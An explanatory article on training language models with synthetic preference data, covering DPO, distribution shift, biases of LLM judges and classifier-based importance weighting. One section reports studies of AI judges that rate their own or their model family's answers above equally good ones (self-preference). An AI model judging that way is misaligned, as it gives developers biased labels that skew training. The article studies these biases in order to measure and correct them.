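# Robust preference alignment when the training data is synthetic

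## What is preference alignment, and how can synthetic data shift it?

Preference alignment is a late stage of language-model training in which developers adjust a model so that its responses match what people prefer. A model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This does not necessarily make it answer questions helpfully or safely, since the internet contains many answers people would not want. Developers then usually fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller, more selective dataset) on examples of good answers, and after that on comparisons between answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that judgments about which of two answers is better are often easier to collect than expert-written answers.

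Records of such comparisons are called preference data. Each record contains a prompt and two or more responses, ranked by which is better. Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so developers increasingly use other language models to write the responses, rank them, or both. The resulting synthetic preference data is cheap and plentiful, but it can differ systematically from what people would have chosen, and a model trained on it learns those differences. Robust preference alignment is the attempt to train a model well despite them.

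### One prompt, from question to training signal

*Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "How do you make your own pizza dough?" as an illustration. One answer is three short sentences about mixing flour, salt and water and then kneading. A longer answer covers yeast, oil, a floured surface, a baking sheet and garlic powder. Suppose a model has produced both, and a labeller marks the short one as better. The prompt, the two answers and the mark make up one training example.

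Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe this process at scale in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine model-written answers to each prompt, yielding between six and 36 pairs per prompt. Although the labellers were carefully screened, they agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons, so it makes more sense to treat a preference as a probability than as a fact about the two answers.

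The usual way to do that is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the gap between two scores fixes the chance that a person prefers one to the other:

```
p(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [ exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂) ]
                   = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )
```

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities.

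Nobody observes r directly, so developers estimate it with a reward model, which stands in for people's judgment of a response. It is usually a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. Developers train it by finding the parameters that make the labellers' recorded choices most probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT, the language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) also apply the term "reward model" to language models that write out a verdict in text (LLM judges) and to the implicit scores inside a method that needs no separate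 reward model.

That method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Rafailov and colleagues start from the same goal, a high score minus a penalty for drift, and use the fact that it has an exact solution. The best model gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), where π_ref is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for the score gives

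```
r(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + (a term that depends on x alone)
```

The last term is very hard to compute. But it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only gaps, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

```
L_DPO(θ) = − E [ log σ( β log π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)
                      − β log π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x) ) ]
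```

In this formula, π_θ is the model in training, with parameters θ, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability it gives to response y after prompt x. The reference model π_ref stays frozen. The labeller preferred response y_w to response y_l. E is the average over the dataset, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

When training starts, the two models are identical, both logarithms are zero, and the loss on any pair is log 2, about 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the short pizza answer and halves that of the long one, the loss on that pair falls to about 0.626. Each update makes y_w more likely and y_l less likely, and the update is larger the more strongly the model's current implicit scores contradict the label. This is a drawback when data quality is doubtful, because the update is just as large when the label is wrong as when the model is wrong.

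Listwise objectives extend this from pairs to ranked sets of more than two responses. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry, treats a ranking as a series of choices in which a person picks the best answer from the whole set, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking an answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. With two answers the model reduces to Bradley–Terry, and the DPO substitution works in the same way. Zhu and colleagues also use two listwise losses with a different form, RRHF and LIRE. RRHF penalizes the model whenever it gives a lower-ranked answer a higher average log-probability per token than a higher-ranked one, and mixes in ordinary fine-tuning. LIRE rescales the model's probabilities for the listed answers to sum to one, then trains the model to put more of that total on answers with high rewards. Because LIRE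 uses the reward values and not only their order, an exaggerated gap between rewards affects the training even when the reward model ranks the answers correctly.

### Writing the responses and ranking them are separate jobs

A model can replace people in writing answers or in ranking them. For InstructGPT, models wrote the answers that people ranked, so even this standard example of human feedback used synthetic responses.

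Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used language models both to write and to judge the answers in *UltraFeedback*, a widely used public dataset. They gathered 63,967 prompts from six existing collections. For each prompt, they randomly chose four models from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to much weaker open models, and had each write an answer. GPT-4 then scored the four answers side by side, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. This produced 255,864 answers and about 340,000 ranked pairs.

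These scores do help predict which answers people prefer. A reward model that Cui and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback alone picked the answer people preferred 66.8% of the time, averaged over four human-labelled datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Adding other public preference data raised the average to 71.0%. Nearly all of that gain was on the three datasets that also supplied training examples. On WebGPT, which they kept out of training, accuracy went from 65.1% to 65.2%. The extra data seem to have helped by resembling the test data rather than by teaching the model something general about human preferences, though four datasets are limited evidence.

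Some projects also split the ranking between people and a language model. Zhong and colleagues describe an early system whose reward model learned harmlessness from a language model's labels and helpfulness from people's. It is easy to lose track of which labels came from people. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes UltraFeedback as a set of human annotations, although GPT-4 produced the scores.

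### Three places where the data can shift

The training data come from the training distribution, P. Training should aim for the target distribution, Q₀, which is the distribution of responses that people prefer, even if a machine wrote them. Any difference between P and Q₀ is a distribution shift.

A preference example has three parts, and its probability splits accordingly. With c for the label that says which response won:

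```
P(x, y₁, y₂, c) = P(x) · P(y₁, y₂ | x) · P(c | x, y₁, y₂)
```

Kim and colleagues use this factorisation. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) applies it within each group of users and also lets the mix of groups shift. Any one of the three factors can be wrong while the other two are correct.

A shift in prompts means that the training questions differ from the ones users ask. Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Public language datasets contain more classification and question answering, because tasks with a definite answer are easy to score. The team fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on two such collections, FLAN and T0. On real users' prompts, these versions won under 30% of comparisons against one fine-tuned on answers that labellers had written.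 This result doesn't isolate the effect of prompt shift, because the answers in those collections also differ in style.

In a response shift, the prompts stay the same but the responses to them change. If people like the three-sentence pizza answer but the training set is full of long ones from chatbots, P(y | x) and Q₀(y | x) differ for that prompt. Zhu and colleagues build their method, DoRA, around a version they call mixture response shift, in which a fraction α of the responses to every prompt comes from Q₀ and the rest come from other sources, such as particular language models.

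A shift in labels changes which answer is marked as preferred, while the answers themselves stay the same. In an invented example, 70% of people prefer the short answer to the long one, but an LLM judge picks the short one only 40% of the time, perhaps because it favours longer answers. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) assigns separate probabilities to the human and machine preferences on the same pair, and defines bias as any gap between them.

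Researchers disagree about which factor to worry about. Kim and colleagues focus on the labels. They argue that developers control how prompts and responses are produced and that more data will resolve the remaining uncertainty about them, whereas noise in people's and judges' preferences persists however much data developers collect. Jian and Yang let both prompts and labels shift but hold the responses fixed, reasoning that an existing dataset already fixes them. Zhu and colleagues put the shift in the responses. The case for ignoring shifts in the responses is good when the model being trained writes its own response pairs and they are refreshed as it changes. It looks much weaker for UltraFeedback, because 17 other models wrote its responses and the trained model may write different ones.

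### Why a low average loss is not enough

DPO and the listwise methods are normally trained by finding the parameters with the lowest mean loss over the training examples. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or average-loss training. With enough data, the mean loss approaches the expected loss under P. Whether the same parameters also give a low loss under Q₀ depends on the shift between P and Q₀.

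For a simple case, let a share α of the training examples come from Q₀ and the rest from some other distribution Q₁. Write ℓ(θ) for the loss on an example, and let θ* be the parameters that minimise expected loss under Q₀, so that the gradient of that loss is zero there. Then

```
E_P[ℓ(θ)]   = α E_Q₀[ℓ(θ)] + (1 − α) E_Q₁[ℓ(θ)]
∇E_P[ℓ(θ*)] = (1 − α) ∇E_Q₁[ℓ(θ*)]
```

Unless θ* is also a flat point for Q₁, the second line is not zero. Training will then lower its average loss by moving away from the parameters that serve people best.

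Suppose a share α of the labels on the pizza pair comes from people and the rest from the judge. The model then minimises average loss by predicting that the short answer is preferred with probability 0.7α + 0.4(1 − α). If people supply half the labels, this is 55%, which is below the 70% that human labels alone would give but still ranks the short answer first. If they supply less than a third, it falls below 50% and the model learns to rank the long answer first. Collecting ten times as many labels in the same proportions makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

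A shift in the prompts alone need not do this kind of damage. If the model is flexible enough to fit each prompt separately, the best behaviour on each one is the same under P and Q₀, and average-loss training will find it provided the training prompts cover the ones that matter. Much the same holds for a shift in responses, as long as their labels are correct. Real models, however, have limited capacity and data, so they trade errors on some examples against errors on others, and the training mix determines which examples they fit better. A shift in labels is worse because it changes the optimum itself, which extra flexibility cannot correct.

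There are two broad ways to handle the difference between P and Q₀. The first is to estimate the difference and correct for it, either by giving more weight to examples that resemble the target or by using a small set of human-labelled pairs to measure how far the machine labels distort the loss. This needs some trustworthy data from the target, and the correction can be no better than the estimate. The second is to guard against a range of differences by minimising the worst expected loss over many distributions near P. This can work without any samples from Q₀, but someone has to choose how wide the range is, and a model trained against distributions that never occur may do worse on the actual target. DoRA combines the two approaches by using a classifier to estimate which examples resemble the target, then guarding against the worst case over the reweighted losses during training.

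## How do AI-generated preferences differ from human ones?

Current LLM judges agree with a person about which of two chatbot answers is better roughly four times in five. People don't always agree with one another either, so this rate alone is weak evidence against AI labels. The pattern of the judges' errors matters more, because some errors consistently favor a certain kind of answer, and a model trained on those labels learns the same bias.

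### How often judges and people agree

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 AI judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. One of their three test sets was MT-Bench, which has 2,391 comparisons labeled by human experts. On the comparisons that people didn't call a tie, the judges matched the human label 79% to 85% of the time.

Newer AI judges were hardly better than older ones at predicting which answer people prefer. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, matched people on 83.2% of comparisons, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, matched them on 84.8%. The improvement was much larger on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, with scores of 66.7% for GPT-4o and 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. One possible reason for the small gain on MT-Bench is that its human labels are inconsistent, which would limit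 any judge's score.

Some agreement happens by luck. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

```
κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)
```

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The judge with the highest κ on MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched people 84.9% of the time but had a κ of only 0.51. Norman and colleagues take this gap as a sign that raw agreement overstates how well judges match people. Chance can't easily explain the whole gap, though, because 84.9% agreement would give a κ of 0.70 if the judge and the people each chose either answer half the time. The rest probably comes from ties, which the percentage leaves out and κ appears to include.

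The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, which is a κ of about 0.45 if their choices were evenly split. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), 100 students compared answers to online questions, and the average κ between two students was 0.67 to 0.76, depending on the kind of AI answer in the pair. The judges' range on MT-Bench, 0.38 to 0.51, is close to the labellers' κ and well below the students'. The prompts and the treatment of ties differ, so these numbers aren't a sound basis for ranking judges against people. But they suggest that, on some kinds of prompt, an AI label predicts a person's choice about as well as another person's label would.

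AI labels may even be better than human ones in places. Zhong and colleagues point out that people struggle to evaluate work beyond their own abilities. Training models on each kind of label and comparing the results is a more direct test than measuring agreement. RLTHF makes this comparison for its method of adding human corrections to AI labels.

### Random errors and systematic errors

Suppose again that 70% of people prefer the short pizza answer to the long one. A careless labeller who flips a fifth of people's labels at random would record a preference of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%. More generally, if the true share is p and the labeller flips a share ε of the labels, the recorded share is

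```
p′ = (1 − ε) p + ε (1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)
```

Random flips pull the preference towards 50%, but never past it if the flip rate ε is below one half. The model still learns to rank the short answer first, but with less confidence than it should. More data makes the order clearer, and some training losses designed for label noise can also correct this shrinkage when ε is known.

The LLM judge in the earlier example picked the short answer only 40% of the time, compared with 70% for people, because it favoured length. In Bradley–Terry terms, the score gap for people is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 in favour of the short answer. For the judge it is −0.41, so its length bias shifts the gap by about 1.25 points towards the longer answer. More labels from this judge would only make the 40% estimate more precise.

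Asking an AI judge to compare the same answers again doesn't reveal its position bias. Norman and colleagues found reliability above 0.95 across repeated runs for Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though both judges' verdicts depended heavily on which answer came first.

### Position and length

The best-known biases of LLM judges were reported in the first work on the subject, by Zheng and colleagues in 2023. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), they found that LLM judges agreed well with people but were swayed by the order of the answers, and favoured longer answers and answers they had written themselves. The three biases have since developed differently.

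Position bias is still common. To measure it, Norman and colleagues showed each MT-Bench pair in both orders and calculated how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The difference ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Large recent models tended to do better, but GPT-5.4 was 8.3 points off. A judge can average near zero and still be inconsistent on many individual pairs. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts after a swap 31.4% of the time on average, and the best judge 24.4%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports rates from 25% to 76% for three smaller judges.

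The direction of an AI judge's position bias can change from task to task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the first answer most of the time on 21 of 29 questions. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on summaries, and it chose the second one in 273 of the 329 pairs where order affected the verdict. A correction based on one task could therefore worsen the bias on another.

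*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that reordering the criteria in a scoring rubric changed the top-ranked candidate on 15% to 41% of prompts. This could affect training directly, since the top-ranked candidate often becomes the chosen response in a preference dataset.

Even so, position bias is probably the easiest of the three to live with, because position is not a property of the response. If developers randomise the order, a bonus of b for the first position helps each answer half the time. With a true score gap of Δ, the average label is then

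```
½ σ(Δ + b) + ½ σ(Δ − b)
```

The preference averaged over both answer orders is always on the same side of 50% as σ(Δ). A position bonus of 1 turns a 70% preference into 66%, so the bias acts like random noise. It becomes systematic again if the developers always list one model's answers first.

Norman and colleagues report that length bias has nearly vanished, with the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They contrast this with 2023 papers that attributed 20–40% of the variance to verbosity. But these are different measures, and the new one comes from a single rubric and doesn't hold quality fixed. A judge could favour the longer of two equally good answers and still show no overall correlation if the longer answers in the test set were slightly worse. The bias does seem to have shrunk, though perhaps by less than it appears from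 the raw numbers.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to rank its own output above equally good output from other sources. It is hard to measure because one must first establish that the outputs are equally good, and a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how different judges rank the same answers to medical questions, and finds that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Seven of the eight judges still showed this bias without the scoring rubric. Hiding which model wrote each answer made little difference. Judges also favoured other models from their own family by about as much, so using a sibling model as the judge is unlikely to help.

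Other work finds much less self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports no significant effect across ten judges after allowing for differences in quality, although individual judges varied a good deal. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, offer an explanation for some of the earlier positive results. A model that gets a question wrong is often bad at judging answers to it, so it may vote for its own wrong answer out of confusion. They therefore swapped in another model's equally wrong answer and measured how much the vote changed. On one open-ended benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers 39.1% of the vote on average, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave to inferior answers by other models. For Gemma 2 9B, the excess was 22.9 points. About half of the results they re-examined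 remained statistically significant.

Self-preference seems to be real for some judges, but smaller than first measured. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) links it to response style and to the judge's later training data. Familiarity may also play a part, since earlier work found that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text that is easy for the model to predict. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, measured a median perplexity for Llama 3.1 8B of 1.3 on its own answers, 2.6 on other models' answers and 7.0 on human answers.

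They then fine-tuned the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 on answers to a common set of prompts. The answers came from people, from a single Llama model, or from a mix of four models. Each fine-tuned model then judged pairs of summaries of 100 news articles, with each pair shown in both orders. The self-preference score is the judge's average preference for Llama's summaries minus that for the others. The second score compares all AI summaries with human ones in the same way. A score of zero means no preference, and scores given as a range cover source models of different sizes.

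| Fine-tuning data | Self-preference, 8B | Self-preference, 70B | AI over human, 8B | AI over human, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.258 | 0.238 | 0.558 | 0.620 |
| One model | 0.193 | 0.122 to 0.179 | 0.368 | 0.598 to 0.613 |
| Four models | 0.159 | 0.115 to 0.126 | 0.309 | 0.488 to 0.613 |
| People | −0.013 | 0.060 | −0.013 | 0.498 |

Training on human data reduced self-preference the most. After this training, the 8B judge chose each source's summaries almost exactly half the time, so its self-preference appeared to be gone. An unbiased judge would do that if the summaries were all equally good, but so would a judge that could no longer tell them apart. The 70B result is more informative because self-preference fell by three quarters while the judge kept strong preferences, including one for AI summaries over human ones. Part of that preference may be justified, since the scores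 don't adjust for quality.

### AI preference and real engagement

All of this evidence comes from judges and annotators who were asked to respond. Zhang and colleagues also studied unprompted votes. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, and ranked answers by votes within each question to avoid comparing popular questions with obscure ones. For 900 questions, they kept one real answer at each of four vote levels and had four models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 70B) write answers aimed at each level. They define "AI preference" as whatever the models change as the target level rises.

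A language model scored every answer for logic (explicit claims and evidence), affect (emotion and appeals to values) and expression (such as memorable phrasing). On a sample of 100 questions, its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators. As the target level rose, the models added explicit reasoning. In DeepSeek's answers to subjective questions, the correlation between logic and target level was 0.64. Among real answers to the same questions, votes had a correlation of −0.08 with logic and 0.22 with expression.

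The team also trained a predictor to estimate an answer's level from these scores. After training on AI answers, it ranked other AI answers almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.95) but failed to rank real ones (−0.07). Four LLM judges that ranked the real answers directly had rank correlations between −0.13 and 0.18.

As Zhang and colleagues note, however, votes are not the same as considered preference, which is what a person would choose after reading the alternatives with care. Votes depend on when an answer appeared, who wrote it, how the site's algorithm displayed it and what the community likes to reward. A voter may be upvoting a joke or a shared opinion, and may never have read the other answers.

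The study's own human test disagreed with the votes. The 100 students saw AI and real answers side by side, unlabelled. The majority judged the real answer more human-looking in 93.3% of 134 pairs, yet preferred the AI answer in 60.4%. When the researchers rewrote AI answers to remove over-explained passages, that share rose to 67.4%, although the confidence intervals overlap. The test has weaknesses, since it asked which answer a student would "like or endorse" and put both questions on one page, but it compares the answers directly. The study is good evidence that models and online voters reward different qualities, and much weaker evidence that AI labels misjudge what people want from an assistant. A developer who defined the target distribution Q₀ by votes would get a different assistant from one who defined it by side-by-side choices.

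### How a source's style enters the trained model

AI-written responses also differ from human ones before anyone labels them. On Schaffelder and Gatt's prompts, the models' answers were about three times as long as people's and more similar to one another in wording. The range of meanings differed only slightly.

A result by Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, shows how such differences pass into a model. Let π_w be the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt and π_l the distribution of rejected ones. If training fits the data perfectly, DPO ends at

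```
π_DPO(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · [ π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x) ]^(1/β)
```

The theorem assumes that each chosen response is drawn independently of the rejected one. It does not need the Bradley–Terry model to be true. To see why it holds, take two responses a and b to the same prompt. The data show a beating b with probability π_w(a)π_l(b), and b beating a with probability π_w(b)π_l(a). DPO fits these odds with its implicit score, h(y) = β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], so at the optimum

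```
h(a) − h(b) = log [ π_w(a) π_l(b) / ( π_w(b) π_l(a) ) ]
            = log [ π_w(a)/π_l(a) ] − log [ π_w(b)/π_l(b) ]
```

Each response's score is therefore the logarithm of its own chosen-to-rejected ratio, plus a constant. Dividing by β and taking exponentials gives the theorem.

Suppose that 60% of chosen answers and 50% of rejected answers use headings, and that headings are unrelated to anything else about the answers. The odds of headings are 1.5 to 1 among the chosen answers and 1 to 1 among the rejected ones, so at its optimum DPO multiplies the reference model's odds by 1.5^(1/β). With β = 1, a model that used headings half the time would move to 60%. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the multiplier is about 58 and the share rises to 98%. Real training usually stops well short of this optimum, so 98% is not a forecast, but DPO can amplify a slight preference in the data.

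A judge that favors headings would produce such a lean, and so could a stronger model that happens to use them, even if every label is correct. If that model's answers nearly always have headings, the data will contain few good answers without them, and so little evidence that the answers won for other reasons. The theorem applies only approximately here, because in real data whether a response wins often depends on the particular response it is compared with.

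Pan and colleagues' experiments support the emphasis on chosen responses. Using UltraFeedback prompts, they held the rejected response at the worst of five quality levels and raised the chosen one from the second-worst level to the best. The score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation, rose from 25.8 to 36.5. When they kept the best chosen response and varied the rejected one, scores stayed between 33.6 and 36.5. This evidence is somewhat circular because a reward model set the quality levels and a language model judges AlpacaEval 2, so part of the improvement may be in the model's appeal to AI judges.

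Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that, in theory, DPO gives no direct signal about a response that is missing from the data. If the dataset contains only long pizza recipes, the model gets no direct signal to write the three-sentence one. In practice, training also affects similar text. When they trained on a single pair, the probability of a response close in meaning to the preferred one also rose.

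### What happens over repeated rounds

Developers often repeat the process, with the trained model writing new responses, a judge labelling them and the model training again. In the standard version that Kim, Bai and colleagues describe, the model from each round becomes the reference for the next. This lets a constant bias build up. Let r be the score people would give, and suppose the judge adds a bonus b to any response with some feature, with s(y) = 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. If every round reaches its optimum and covers all the relevant responses, then after T rounds

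```
π_T(y | x) ∝ π_0(y | x) · exp( T · [ r(x, y) + b · s(y) ] / β )
```

If two answers are equally good but only one has the feature, and b/β is 0.5, each round multiplies the odds of choosing the one with the feature by about 1.65. A model that begins by choosing it 20% of the time will choose it 75% of the time after five rounds. Keeping the original model as the reference throughout would prevent this compounding, because the bonus would count only once.

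Repeated training can help because, by the same formula, real quality compounds too. With an unbiased judge, each round moves the model towards better answers. Kim, Bai and colleagues prove that repeated DPO converges in a simplified model, but they assume labels that follow the true reward. With a biased judge, repeated training moves the model towards the answers the judge scores highest, which may not be the ones people like best. If the model is also its own judge, the bonus could grow as the model's style becomes more uniform and more familiar to it.

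The clearest evidence that damage from synthetic data accumulates comes from ordinary fine-tuning. Schaffelder and Gatt review work in which models trained repeatedly on their own output gradually got worse at predicting human text and used less varied vocabulary and syntax. In their own experiments, which used a single round of tuning, models tuned on answers from one source predicted human text less well than models tuned on answers from four.

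Some of the evidence is reassuring. In the same experiments, training Llama on Llama's answers lowered its self-preference, from 0.258 to 0.193 for the 8B model, whereas a self-reinforcing loop would have raised it. Pan and colleagues found that a small amount of a model's own output can help. When the chosen responses were good, using the model's own text as the rejected responses in 10% of the data raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4, though the score on a truthfulness test fell by about two points. When the chosen responses were poor, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose only from 25.8 to 27.7. The chosen responses came from outside the model, which probably limited how far it could drift.

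None of these experiments runs several rounds of preference training with a biased judge and measures the bias after each round. The idea that a judge's bias compounds is so far a prediction from the mathematics and the fine-tuning results, and the size of this effect in practice is unknown.

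## How can a classifier estimate which data resemble human-preferred responses?

A developer who has some examples from the target distribution Q₀ can train a classifier to tell them apart from the training data. The classifier estimates the probability that each training example came from the target, and a short formula turns that probability into a weight on the example's loss. If the weights were exact, the weighted average loss over synthetic data would equal the average loss over human-preferred data. In practice the weights are estimates, and a small error in the probability can cause a large error in the weight.

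### Making one dataset stand in for another

Let z be one example, which may include a prompt, its responses and their ranking, and let ℓ(z) be its loss. The expected loss under the target is a sum over all possible examples. Multiplying and dividing each term by P(z) turns it into an average over the training distribution:

```
E_Q₀[ℓ(z)] = Σ Q₀(z) ℓ(z)
           = Σ P(z) · [Q₀(z)/P(z)] · ℓ(z)
           = E_P[ w(z) ℓ(z) ],      where w(z) = Q₀(z)/P(z)
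```

The density ratio w(z) is the importance weight, so an example that is three times as common in the target data as in the training data counts three times. The identity holds only if P(z) is above zero wherever Q₀(z) is, because reweighting cannot add examples that never occur in the training data.

Suppose 20% of the pizza answers in the training data are short, compared with 60% in the target data. The short answers get a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and the long ones 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If the model's loss is 0.9 on short answers and 0.4 on long ones, its unweighted average loss on the training data is 0.50. The weighted average is 0.70, the same as the average loss on the target data.

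Weighting can also correct labels, but only if z includes them. In the earlier example, 70% of people preferred the short answer and the LLM judge picked it 40% of the time. Weighting the records in which the short answer wins by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 and the others by 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 restores the 70%. A classifier given only the responses assigns both kinds of record the same weight, so the judge's bias remains.

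Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed this kind of weighting in 2000 for covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between input and output stays the same.

### From a classifier's output to a weight

Developers can't compute the probability that a human-preferred response has a particular wording, so they have to estimate w from samples. Estimating Q₀ and P separately and then dividing works badly for complex data such as text, because the errors compound. In the late 2000s, Masashi Sugiyama and colleagues developed methods that estimate the ratio directly. Classification is a simple way to do this, and *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) cites work on it from as early as 1998. Grover and colleagues used it in 2019 to correct for differences between a generative model's samples and real data. DoRA's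 calibration factor also comes from a classifier.

Suppose a developer mixes n_Q examples from the target with n_P from the training data. By Bayes' rule, the probability c(z) that example z came from the target is

```
c(z) = n_Q Q₀(z) / [ n_Q Q₀(z) + n_P P(z) ]
```

Dividing c by 1 − c cancels the denominator and leaves the odds:

```
c(z) / (1 − c(z)) = (n_Q/n_P) · Q₀(z)/P(z)

w(z) = γ · c(z) / (1 − c(z)),      where γ = n_P/n_Q
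```

The factor γ corrects for the difference in size between the two samples. If there are ten times as many training examples as target examples, γ is 10. A classifier that cannot distinguish the two samples would output 1/11 for every example, and the formula would correctly give each one a weight of 1.

The formula needs the probability that an example comes from the target, so a correct guess about the source is not enough. The usual logarithmic loss encourages the classifier to output this probability. If a share p of the examples like z come from the target, the expected loss for an output c, −p log c − (1 − p) log(1 − c), is lowest at c = p.

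With samples of equal size, γ is 1. An output of 0.5 then gives a weight of 1, 0.9 gives 9, and 0.99 gives 99. The small increase from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the example count eleven times as much.

### How the weights fail

A classifier is well calibrated if about 90% of the examples to which it gives a probability of 0.9 come from the target. A classifier can be accurate without being calibrated, and poor calibration near 1 makes the weights very inaccurate. If the right output is 0.99, the weight should be 99, but an output of 0.985 gives 66 and an output of 0.995 gives 199. An error of the same size near 0.5 changes the weight by only 2%. Overconfidence also distorts the weights, since a classifier that doubles the log-odds squares the weight and turns 9 into 81. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues note in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey of density ratios for sequences,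 that a score that separates two sources well needs separate calibration checks before anyone can trust it as a ratio.

Correct weights can still be too uneven to use. If a handful of examples carry most of the total weight, the weighted loss depends on those few and changes a great deal from one sample to the next. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted examples would give an equally steady average:

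```
n_eff = ( Σ wᵢ )² / Σ wᵢ²
```

If 990 of 1,000 examples have a weight of 1 and the other ten have a weight of 9, the effective sample size is 648. If the ten have a weight of 99 instead, it falls to about 40. The formula is a rough guide because it assumes that the losses are unrelated to the weights. It also overestimates the effective sample size when the sample happens to contain none of the rare examples with very large weights.

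Long responses make this worse, because the ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. Chen and colleagues show that if the token ratios are independent and identically distributed, the mean squared weight grows exponentially with length. If it is 1.05 for a single token, which is a slight mismatch, it is 1.05^100, or about 131, for a response of 100 tokens. The effective sample size of 1,000 such responses is then about eight.

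A different failure occurs when the training data lack part of the target altogether. Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a severe case of uneven weights, because limiting the weights can stabilize the estimates but cannot recover the missing data. Effective sample size does not detect this problem. If 60% of the target answers are short but every training answer is long, each training answer has a true weight of 0.4. Because the weights are equal, 1,000 examples have an effective size of 1,000, even though most of the target is missing.

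The average of the true weights over the training data equals the share of the target that the data covers, which is 1 when coverage is complete and 0.4 here. An average far from 1 therefore suggests missing coverage or poor calibration. This check works only on weights that have not already been rescaled to average 1.

### Why a perfect classifier is the worst case

If a classifier separates the two sources perfectly, the distributions do not overlap and weighting cannot work. Every training example gets an output and a weight near 0. Once developers rescale the weights, the few examples with slightly higher outputs dominate the loss. Suppose the classifier outputs 0.0001 for 998 training examples and 0.1 for the other two. Those two account for about 69% of the total weight, and the effective sample size is about four.

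The classifier's accuracy also gives an upper bound on the overlap between the distributions. With equal numbers of samples from each, they share at most 2 × (1 − accuracy) of their probability mass, so 90% accuracy on new examples means an overlap of at most 20%. A classifier that does no better than chance gives all examples equal weight. This is correct if the distributions match, but it doesn't help if the classifier is too weak to detect a difference.

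A classifier will probably be accurate whenever the target examples come from people and the training examples come from models. Schaffelder and Gatt found that models' answers tend to be much longer than people's, so length alone would separate many of them. Formatting and patterns typical of a particular model would separate more. Such a classifier detects AI-written text and gives more weight to examples that look human.

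People don't necessarily prefer text that looks human-written. The students in Zhang and colleagues' test usually judged the human-written answer more human-looking, but more often preferred the AI one. In such a case, the classifier may be estimating its ratio correctly. The problem is that the target sample represents text people wrote, while developers wanted text people prefer.

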